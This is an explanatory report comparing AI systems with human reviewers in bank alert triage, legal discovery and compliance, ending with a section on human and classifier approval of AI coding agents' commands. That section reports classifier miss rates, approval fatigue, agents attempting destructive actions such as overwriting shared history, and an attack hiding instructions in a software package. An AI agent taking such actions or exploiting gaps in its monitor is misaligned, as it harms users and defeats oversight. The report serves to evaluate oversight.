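The work may also be arranged so that people can't correct the worst errors. If analysts see only the alerts that the AI flags, they won't find the 30 suspicious ones it missed. Their review can reduce false alarms, but it can't increase the number of suspicious alerts caught and may lower it.

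### Whether the person is there to improve accuracy

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring a person to oversee an algorithm assume people can tell good algorithmic advice from bad, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. He thinks such rules can make matters worse, because they make a faulty system look safe and shift blame from the officials who chose it and the vendors who sold it to the worker who approved its output. He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

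The experiments mostly support Green on average accuracy. The strongest reply is that the person may be there for reasons other than average accuracy. Imai (2025), who worked on the Wisconsin trial, said in a seminar on it that "we may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable". A customer whose account the bank closes may want a person to hear her appeal. An analyst may also recognise a new kind of laundering that the AI has not encountered, though catching it would hardly change average accuracy over 10,000 alerts.

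These are good reasons to involve a person, but they don't justify having one approve every decision. An appeal needs a person only when a customer complains, and a person can help with unusual cases only if the bank can identify them. Accountability requires someone with the time, information and authority to refuse a recommendation. An analyst who approves hundreds of recommendations a day has little of these, and Green fears that people in her position will be held responsible for the errors.

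Each purpose also needs its own test. If the analyst handles appeals, the bank should measure how many wrong decisions she reverses and how many correct ones she upholds. If she is there for unusual cases, the bank should plant cases in her workload that involve schemes the AI was not built to detect. If neither test shows a benefit, the bank should state that it is paying her for accountability.

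### A test plan for the bank

The bank can copy the Wisconsin design. For a year, it would randomly assign each of its 288,000 alerts either to the existing process or to the same process with the AI's recommendation shown to the analyst. The AI would also judge every alert in the first group, but no one would see its answers. People would make every decision, so the test would not need permission to let the AI act alone.

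The bank should randomise alerts rather than analysts. If 20 analysts used the AI and 20 did not, chance differences in skill could easily produce a gap of 3 percentage points. But if the same analysts work both with and without the AI, their unaided decisions could change as they learn from it or lose practice by relying on it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly in the Polish colonoscopy study, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The bank can check for such changes by comparing the unaided decisions with its frozen baseline.

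Because of selective labels, the bank won't learn how many suspicious alerts each group missed, but by the Wisconsin reasoning it can compare the groups without those numbers. The two groups should contain about the same number of suspicious alerts, so if one group catches 60 more, it has missed about 60 fewer. The investigators shouldn't know which group an alert came from.

To score the AI alone, the bank must also investigate some alerts that the AI would have flagged and the analysts closed. The unaided group would have about 5,900 of these. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 50 suspicious ones, enough for a reasonable estimate of what the AI alone would have added.

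Chance would still blur the comparison between the groups. Each would contain about 2,880 suspicious alerts, and even if the AI's advice had no effect, the number caught would typically differ by about 70, or 2.4 points on the miss rate. Seeded cases would help, since splitting 1,600 varied ones between the groups would give a typical error of about 2 points on those cases. The bank should also plant some wrong recommendations to measure automation bias directly, and stop any resulting decision before it affects a customer. Analysts should first practise on cases with known answers and get feedback, so that the test doesn't measure beginners' performance.

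It should agree in advance what each result would mean.

| Result | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| Analysts using AI do no better than the existing process | Reject the tool as an adviser, unless it saves enough time and the shortfall is within the margin |
| They beat the existing process but not the AI alone | Name the purpose of the human review, test it, and consider dividing the work differently |
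| They beat both | Adopt the combination and keep measuring overrides |

If the middle result occurs, the bank could have an analyst and the AI judge each alert separately and send disagreements to another analyst, much as the screening clinics did. In the bank's original results, the existing process and the AI both caught the same 150 suspicious alerts, and one or the other caught 34 more. If the extra analyst judged three-quarters of those 34 correctly, the total would be about 175, more than either caught alone. She would also have to review at least 98 harmless alerts, and probably several hundred.

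The vendor will probably offer a new model before the year is over. The bank should keep the old one until the test ends, then run the new one alone on the stored alerts, which takes little work. It shouldn't assume that analysts using the new model will improve by the same amount. In the Yale trial, better models produced better answers alone, but people using them did no better work.

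## How AI and human reviewers compare in compliance work

The bank's trial would take a year, so in the meantime its compliance officer will want to know how AI has compared with people elsewhere. Litigation has the longest record, because lawyers have to sort huge collections of documents and researchers have measured how well they do it.

### Lawyers and software on the same documents

In American civil cases, each side must give the other its relevant documents, a process called discovery. Lawyers can badly overestimate how many of these documents they find. In 1985 Blair and Maron studied lawyers who searched about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit over a San Francisco train accident. The lawyers thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20% (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010, *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*).

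Keyword searches like those are unreliable, so many firms had lawyers read every document instead. Roitblat and colleagues tested whether software could replace that reading. When the phone company Verizon bought its rival MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents, and 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million of them. The review ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months and cost $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers judged a random sample of 5,000 of the documents without seeing the lawyers' decisions. Two companies also ran their own software over the collection.

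| Who judged the documents again | Agreement with the lawyers | Share of the lawyers' relevant documents found | Share of selected documents that the lawyers also judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team A | 75.6% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Human team B | 72.0% | 53.9% | 18.3% |
| Software C | 83.2% | 45.8% | 27.1% |
| Software D | 83.6% | 52.7% | 29.5% |

The software agreed with the lawyers more often than the new human teams did. However, the lawyers had judged only about 10% of the documents relevant, so much of this agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still higher for the software (0.25 and 0.29) than for the human teams (0.16 and 0.15) when calculated from the published counts.

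All four values are low, partly because the lawyers' decisions are an unreliable answer key. Roitblat and colleagues think the lawyers' long hours almost certainly caused fatigue and inattention. Oot, a co-author and senior Verizon litigator, later settled the disagreements between the two human teams, which produced a second answer key. Team A missed 51% of the relevant documents by the lawyers' key but only 23% by the second. The second key favors the teams because it counts every decision they agreed on as correct. The study therefore can't show how many relevant documents anyone actually missed, but it is good evidence that software could reproduce the lawyers' decisions at least as well as a second group of people could.

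The federal rules require a reasonable inquiry rather than a perfect one. Roitblat and colleagues considered the usual practice of having people read each document reasonable, so they thought software that does as well should count as reasonable too. This argument is only as strong as the existing process it uses as a baseline, and the two teams of experienced reviewers agreed with each other on just 70% of the documents.

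### What the courts accepted

A federal court in New York took a similar view in 2012. In *Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Judge Andrew Peck allowed a party to use computer-assisted review and noted that the rules don't require perfection. In an extract reproduced in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, he wrote that the chosen method should have higher recall and precision than the alternative, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. Recall is the share of relevant documents a reviewer finds, or 100% minus the miss rate.

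For this, Peck cited a 2011 article by Grossman and Cormack themselves. They used results from an annual research event run by NIST, the US standards agency, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron in response to mock document requests written by lawyers. For five of these requests, Grossman and Cormack compared teams that used software with law students or professional reviewers who read samples of the documents. A senior lawyer made the final decision on disputed documents.

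On average, the teams with software found 77% of the relevant documents and the human reviewers found 59%, but that difference could be due to chance. Precision, the share of selected documents that were relevant, was 85% for the teams with software and 32% for the human reviewers, a difference too large to be due to chance. The teams with software also read only about 2% of the documents. The share of relevant documents that the human reviewers found ranged from 25% to 80% across requests, and on a request about football and gambling they did as well as the software team.

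Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed. They classed 65% of the misses as plain errors, such as rejecting an email about shredding when the request concerned the destruction of documents. They considered only 4% debatable, which weakens the argument that most of the misses were differences of opinion.

The design had biases in both directions. Cormack's team did four of the five software-assisted reviews. The teams could question the senior lawyer about what counted as relevant and appeal to that lawyer when they disagreed with the human reviewers. The human reviewers had advantages too, because any error of theirs that nobody appealed counted as correct and they had more detailed written guidance. A person also checked every document that Cormack's team selected. The results therefore favour people using software over people reading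 everything, but they don't show what the software could do alone.

In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck added that courts should not hold computer-assisted review to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. A bank should take some care in borrowing that standard, because no opponent looks for what the bank missed when it closes an alert. In a lawsuit, the other side reads what it receives, may notice gaps and can ask the judge to order more.

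### Language models against reviewers

Newer evidence on language models shows that comparisons with people can easily mislead. In a case study for the law firm Redgrave, Keeling and colleagues compared aiR, a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity, with a managed review in which people used an older machine-learning tool. The AI had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, compared with 64.4% and 39.2% for the managed review. For every 100 relevant documents, the AI found about 23 more than the managed review but also wrongly selected about 119 more, or about five for each additional relevant document it found.

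*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) argues that these results aren't comparable. People screened the documents that the older tool selected, but nobody screened the AI's selections. There were also different ideas of what was relevant among the first-line reviewers, the person who wrote the AI's instructions and the expert whose judgements served as the answer key. A high score may therefore show only that someone's idea of relevance was close to the expert's. The two methods also struck different balances between recall and precision.

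The reanalysis first counted as relevant every document that the older tool selected, and then instead let the first-line reviewers make the final decisions. The differences between the AI and the managed review essentially vanished either way. The invented bank would make the same mistake if it compared an AI agent's unchecked flags with the final decisions of its two-stage process.

Legal invoice review resembles everyday compliance work because reviewers check each charge against a client's billing rules. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), the best language models made the right decision on 92% of invoices, compared with 72% for the best human reviewers. The human reviewers included early-career lawyers, experienced lawyers and legal operations staff. Reviewing an invoice cost $4.17 to $4.47 with a person and at most $0.13 with a model.

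The researchers also scored the individual lines of each invoice with the F-score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F = 2PR / (P + R).

The best models scored 81% and the best human reviewers 43%. The models date from early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

Another human team supplied the reference answers, though, and the billing guidelines were in simplified plain English that left room for interpretation, so some of the human "errors" may have been reasonable readings that differed from that team's. The researchers also attribute errors to memory load, since reviewers have to recall and apply many rules under time pressure. A checklist beside the invoice might close part of the gap cheaply, and a company should try one before concluding that its staff can't do the job. The accuracy figures also don't show whether people approved bad invoices or rejected good ones,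 and these errors have different consequences.

### Sanctions matches

Huyut's test of AI models on sanctions alerts compared them with rules rather than human analysts. None of the models passed when the faulty records were left out. They did save work, sending between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator, compared with 24.4 for the rule that applied the date policy exactly.

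The name-matching software that raised the alerts missed more listed people than the models did. It found every listed person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, but only 69% of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. A second matching method raised that to 74%. The analysts' miss rate doesn't count people who never triggered an alert, so a bank's baseline for sanctions work should also cover the software.

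The three models made different kinds of mistakes. One treated small differences in dates of birth as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Another treated names as different when they had typing errors or a changed word order. In 17 of its 24 misses, the third analysed the case correctly but cleared the customer anyway, so an analyst who read only its explanation would have found nothing wrong.

Huyut suggests using a rule to check the date and a model to judge only the name, a combination the study didn't test. The models judged dates correctly in about 98% of alerts, but a rule would get them all right. Huyut also suggests that people check a sample of the customers the model clears.

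Adding human reviewers to this test would be fairly easy, because Huyut has published the invented customers. If analysts and a model judged the same cases and disagreed on 4% of the listed people, a test with a 2-point margin would need about 785 listed people, or about 20 for each of the bank's 40 analysts. The bank should mix these cases into the analysts' ordinary work, because listed people made up about 40% of the customers with alerts in Huyut's data, far more than analysts normally see.

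### Money-laundering alerts

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built a system that decides whether to dismiss an alert, keep monitoring the customer or escalate the case. It retrieves relevant policies and customer records, which the language model must cite. The system then changes a fact, for example by removing a payment link to a high-risk business, and checks whether the decision and the reasons change accordingly.

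The system had an F-score of 0.62 for escalations and did better overall than rules, machine-learning models and simpler language-model set-ups. An F-score of 0.62 could mean that it caught 62% of the cases that needed escalation with 62% precision, or only half of them with 82% precision, so the bank can't tell from the score how many cases the system would miss. The test used synthetic data and did not compare the system with human analysts.

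Torres and colleagues report that 98% of the system's citations were valid. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Makes the Decision?* why valid citations may not be enough. They audited a system that monitors Bitcoin transactions, testing it on public data labeled as illicit or lawful. One model gives each transaction a risk score, AI agents gather evidence and regulations, and a language model gives a verdict. Another check can cancel that verdict if the regulations don't support it. Separately, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a sufficiently risky wallet.

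The researchers ran the system with every combination of its components switched on or off and averaged how much each component changed the chance of a flag. The fixed rule accounted for about 94% of that chance. The judge added flags only on lawful transactions, and the later check cancelled most of them. An investigator who read the judge's explanation would often have been reading a justification for the rule's decision.

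The researchers then gave the judge the same evidence with either a low (0.10) or high (0.90) risk score. The small model in the system, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its verdict with the score in 96–100% of cases. On the real Bitcoin transactions, all four models tested changed their verdicts every time. When the researchers replaced the relevant regulations with ones that didn't apply, the small model still flagged 90% of the cases that broke the rules, and whenever it quoted an irrelevant regulation word for word, the quote passed the citation check.

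These results leave open whether language models can judge alerts. The system's standard instructions told the judge to match its verdict to the risk level, which partly explains why it did. The Bitcoin evidence was anonymous numbers that the judge couldn't interpret, so deferring to a fairly good detector was sensible. On cases with readable facts, a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed its verdict only 15% of the time when the score changed, or 5% with neutral instructions. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026.

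The bank should run the same test on its own AI, which only requires changing the score on a few hundred stored alerts. It should also test its analysts by planting cases with misleading scores. If both the analysts and the AI follow the score, they will agree on most alerts, and the bank could mistake that agreement for evidence that both are right.

A system at the Singapore bank OCBC comes closest to a test in daily use. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that looks for money mules, whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money, and a language model that explains each alert to the analysts. Analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts, up from 61% under the old rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 to about 269 a month.

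This is a substantial gain over the rules, but it doesn't measure the analysts' accuracy. The AI was scored against the analysts' own findings, which have the same weakness as past decisions, and the analysts read the AI's explanation before deciding. A persuasive explanation could have raised the confirmation rate by itself, which OCBC could check by withholding the explanation from a random tenth of alerts. The confirmation rate also doesn't show how many mules the system missed, because analysts can investigate only about 100 of the 20,000–30,000 cases it scores each week.

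### Checking a file and judging the advice

Most alerts end in one of a few decisions, but much compliance work needs broader judgement. *Where in the Loop?* (Holmes, 2025) reports a test of six AI models on 120 compliance tasks, run by EQS Group, the compliance software company where Holmes works. The models often scored above 90% on clear, rule-based tasks such as classifying policies. On data analysis, the best model scored 88% and the worst 28%. Holmes concludes that people should keep the decisions that need judgement. However, the test didn't include people, so it doesn't show that they do better on the hard tasks. Compliance officers' scores might have varied just as widely.

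A practitioner who has run large teams of case checkers makes a stronger objection in Financial Reporter (2026). When a UK financial adviser recommends a pension or investment, the firm keeps a file and someone checks it. A file can have every document in place and still contain advice that is wrong for the client. The writer has seen cases he or she considered unsuitable pass the Financial Conduct Authority's own assessment tools, and defensible cases fail them. The writer would use AI to check every file for completeness and keep independent people reviewing 10–20% of cases, the share outside reviewers have often checked, with a focus on the riskiest advice.

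The distinction is sound, but it applies to people too. A human working through a checklist can also approve a tidy file full of bad advice. The writer claims that nothing replaces a person, but supports this with experience rather than error rates, and works for BareRock, an insurer that gives better terms to firms with regular independent reviews. Having several consultancies check the same files blind, as the writer used to do, would be a good test of the claim.

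An advice firm could send 150 files, weighted towards new products, to three consultancies that can't see one another's verdicts or the AI's. The firm should score completeness separately, against a written rule. If the consultancies agree with one another on 80% of files, and the AI agrees with each of them as often, then by this test the AI does as well as a fourth consultancy would. The firm's own checkers should judge the same files. Complaints upheld by the Financial Ombudsman would be a worse standard, because they arrive years later and concern only clients who complained. The writer notes that repeated AI checks of the same work rarely match. The firm should measure how often they do, and give its human checkers some files twice, months apart, to see whether they are more consistent.

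Other compliance tasks need different baselines:

- **Contract review.** The baseline should be whoever reads the contracts now, often junior lawyers or an outside provider, with their usual time and templates. A written list of acceptable terms can supply the answers for standard clauses, and senior lawyers can judge the rest. Missed harmful clauses need a separate count from needless edits, which cost much less.
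- **Content moderation.** The platform should sample posts that moderators left up as well as those they removed. Appeals come mostly from people whose posts were removed, so they reveal little about harmful posts that stayed. Policy specialists who speak the language and have ample time can supply the answers, and the platform should report each language separately.
- **Benefit and tax decisions.** People are entitled to a correct decision, so the careful and competent standard suits this work better than the average caseworker does. Few people appeal against a payment they should not have received. The agency therefore needs to re-examine a random sample of approvals and refusals, and report wrongful refusals separately.

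### What a compliance officer can infer

What a compliance officer can take from these studies depends largely on whether the researchers scored any people.

| Study | What the AI or software was compared with | Were people scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Roitblat and colleagues | Two teams of reviewers | Yes, against other lawyers' decisions |
| Grossman and Cormack, 2011 article | Law students and professional reviewers | Yes, with a senior lawyer settling disputes |
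| *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* | Reviewers using older software | Yes, against an expert's judgements |
| *Better Bill GPT* | Invoice reviewers | Yes, against another team's answers |
| Huyut | Fixed rules | No |
| Torres and colleagues | Rules, machine learning and simpler AI set-ups | No |
| Chaughule and colleagues | Parts of the same system | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | The bank's old rules | No, their findings were the answer key |
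| Holmes | Other AI models | No |

In the document studies, even professional reviewers missed a large share of relevant documents, often through plain error, so there is good reason to doubt that careful human reading is nearly perfect. A compliance officer can reasonably expect an AI to match ordinary reviewers at comparing a document with written criteria, provided she tests it on her own documents. She shouldn't expect the same percentages as in the studies, because 10% of the Verizon documents were relevant and only 2% of the invented bank's alerts are suspicious.

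None of these studies shows whether an AI reviews money-laundering or sanctions alerts better or worse than trained analysts. The alert studies show that AI can raise fewer false alarms than rules and can find more money mules. If a vendor cites such a study as proof of "human-level" performance, the officer should ask for analysts' miss rate and false alarm rate on the same alerts. Without those rates, she has evidence for replacing the rules but not the analysts. She could still use AI for limited tasks, such as checking files for completeness, or comparing names on sanctions alerts while a rule checks the dates and people review a sample of the cleared customers.

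## How AI and people compare at approving the actions of AI agents

An analyst who reviews an alert judges something a customer has already done. An AI agent that works on a company's computers can delete a database or publish a confidential file before anyone checks its work. To prevent this, many agents ask a person or a second AI model to allow or block a command before they run it. Here, a miss is a dangerous command that the reviewer allows, and a false alarm is a harmless one that the reviewer blocks.

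The AI company Anthropic has scored people and an AI on the same commands, which the money-laundering studies did not do. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and it normally asked the user first. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an alternative in which a language model, used as a classifier, decides instead of the user.

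The classifier follows written rules about what is dangerous and what counts as the user's consent. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project folder without approval. For most other actions, the classifier first decides quickly, leaning towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might bias its decisions. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

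### The test with 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers. A research vendor recruited and paid them for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

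The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier's lead over the testers is about 75 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 73 to 78), which is too large to be due to chance. The table also shows that requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about 0.6 points more than the classifier alone, or one extra blocked command per 175 sessions. The testers added so little because they blocked only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those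 it caught.

The experiment measures only misses, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands during the test. Its March article does give a false alarm rate for the classifier outside the test, which was 0.4% on 10,000 commands from the ordinary work of Anthropic's employees. The classifier therefore doesn't catch harmful commands by blocking indiscriminately.

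Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only 20, the test would cover many people but give the classifier very few distinct problems, much like a test built from seeded laundering cases that all copy a few schemes.

### Why people approve almost everything

People who answer many permission prompts in a row tend to stop reading them, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Testers who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so part of the drop may reflect who was still being tested at that point rather than fatigue.

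Fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation, though, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate is not strong evidence of carelessness by itself, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic contrasts the 3% of prompts that users reject with the 39% of the agent's plans that they reject, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. The settings that users choose are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the existing process for those sessions is no review.

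Some approvals are careless because the prompt gives people little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval ("YOLO mode"), often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might show a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. A reviewer can't judge that command without opening the file, so a clearer prompt might improve her performance even if she is no more diligent.

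Many developers approve some of their coding agents' actions without close review, even when they review the agents' code carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents approved without close review more often than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the association remained after the researchers controlled for how much developers used agents.

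The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits, and its sample doesn't represent developers in general. Still, it suggests that a company can't identify careful approvers by their reputation for careful code review and has to test them on approvals.

The same habits make past approvals a poor source of reference answers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Whether the practitioners approved an action depended on its risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and how familiar they were with the agent. The researchers advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since a person may approve actions because they are tired. A classifier trained to copy those approvals would also copy the ones people gave out of fatigue.

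### Whether the baseline was fair

Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product and published the results itself, though the vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers, which gives some protection against bias. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially about attacks in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads.

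Willison also describes an attack that any reviewer might miss. A malicious software package could tell the agent to download some files before running its tests, using a command that looks ordinary. A person would probably approve the command, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which doesn't depend on anyone spotting the bad command.

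The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they had less to lose than at work. But they also knew they were being tested, so it's unclear whether they are more or less careful on an ordinary day.

The August test also largely removed an advantage that real users have over the classifier, which is that they know what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its March article, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent then tried to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier has to guess whether "tidy up" included that. In the August test, the commands were clearly dangerous and the project wasn't the tester's own, so knowing what she had meant gave her little help.

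Anthropic says it was testing whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is the right baseline for choosing a default setting, because it describes the process being replaced, but the wrong one for a company deciding whether the engineer responsible for its main database can stop reviewing changes to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers depend on. In March it said that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

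The baseline also becomes less suitable as auto mode spreads to other apps. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps, not just Claude Code. The figures in its article apply only to Claude Code, and the human baseline comes from professional testers in a coding study. Someone who uses an assistant to book travel or sort email sees different prompts, and may be better or worse at judging them.

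### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic compared real sessions in which people approved commands themselves with sessions in auto mode. It used only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

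Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes. Manual approval would look worse than it is if people keep it for their riskiest projects, and better than it is if cautious people prefer it. A model also did the grading, and Anthropic doesn't report how often people would have agreed with its grades.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could mislead even if the two groups of users were alike. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with auto mode. At those percentages, there would be 63 seriously harmful flagged sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. Auto mode would have a higher rate of these sessions whenever its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Anthropic would need to publish the number of flagged and unflagged sessions in each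 mode to show which rate is higher.

The March article reports a smaller but more realistic test of the classifier, using 52 dangerous actions that agents attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 11% miss rate from August falls inside that range, so the two results don't conflict, although the August commands were clearly dangerous and the classifier may have changed in between.

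The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which is another instance of the selective labels problem. It also can't provide a human miss rate, because human refusals partly determined which cases were included.

The 17% also depends on the company's choice of threshold. The classifier's quick first decision missed 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless commands. The slower second step cut false alarms to 0.4%, about 810 fewer per 10,000 harmless commands, but raised the miss rate to 17%. That is a sensible tradeoff for everyday coding, since a blocked agent usually tries another way, but a company might prefer the stricter first step for commands that touch its live systems.

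Outside testing on ambiguous tasks has found much higher miss rates, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

### How well people oversee agents in other studies

People can do much better than 13.6% under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them. People who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks.

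Several things could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language that described the data, recipient or amount of money. Seven of the 18 actions were unwanted, and people tend to catch a larger share of unwanted actions when they are common. Their better results don't show that they reviewed carefully, since they spent an average of about eight seconds on each action.

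In a second group, an AI model allowed the actions it considered safe and asked people about the rest. It asked about all seven actions that went too far and three of the 11 necessary ones. People approved the seven 46% of the time. They also approved the three necessary actions nearly every time, so the group completed 97% of the necessary work. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven unwanted actions, but also the three necessary ones.

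A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Only about 40% of unwanted actions were blocked overall.

Whether these approvals were errors is debatable, because they were judged against the assigned task. A participant who approved $12 travel insurance because they liked the idea was counted as having missed a problem. The study was also done by one researcher, and the assistant's actions had no real consequences. It is better evidence that people's performance depends on how a system asks them than it is of how many harmful actions they would approve at home.

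Overseeing an agent includes checking what it has done as well as approving its actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browsed the web and kept a record of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would be cheaper than daily tickets, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

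In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it in the third study. People judged 73% of answers correctly with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new display also seems to have made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the old display.

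These samples are tiny, and checking an answer isn't the same as approving a command. But participants spent almost four minutes on each answer, could search the web freely, and were still wrong about a quarter of the time. Giving people more time therefore doesn't guarantee careful review.

### When more prompts make people less safe

If people pay less attention with every prompt, asking them about more commands could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, examines this with a simulation of a filter that allows some commands and sends the rest to a person. The chance that she catches a dangerous command after ℓ earlier prompts is

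r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of prompts she can handle before tiring. If C is 25, she catches everything at first, then loses two percentage points with each further prompt until she catches only 20%. Turan applied this to 125 commands. When the filter sent her 64% of them, 42% of the dangerous commands got through. When it sent her everything, 57% did.

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed curve, and no people took part. A real reviewer isn't perfect when fresh, and nobody has measured how quickly reviewers tire in this kind of work. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. If a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% late in a long session, a filter that kept her fresh would help as long as it sent her more than about 30% of the dangerous commands (0.05 / 0.17), which a fairly poor filter could do.

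But if she blocks only 17% of dangerous commands, she would still approve most of those that a good filter catches. If the filter caught 89% of the dangerous commands and she blocked 17% of those, together they would stop only about 15%. Blocking everything the filter flags would be much safer, unless she reviews flagged commands far more carefully than the testers reviewed ordinary prompts. She might, since she would see few of them and know that each had raised suspicion.

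### What a fairer human baseline would look like

For high-stakes changes, it is fairer to compare the AI with a person who is responsible for the system being changed, such as the customer database, and who sees few prompts and has time to investigate. This person shouldn't be the developer waiting for the agent to finish. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents put users in both roles at once, so the person guarding against a bad action also wants the job done. They recommend deliberate pauses, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating reviewers.

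The prompt should state in plain language what the command would change and whether anyone could undo it. The owner should see the original request, be able to open the files and logs, and be free to ask the developer what she meant. The owner should probably get no more than a handful of prompts a day, so a classifier has to handle the rest. The company would then be comparing the classifier alone with the classifier plus an owner who reviews the most important changes.

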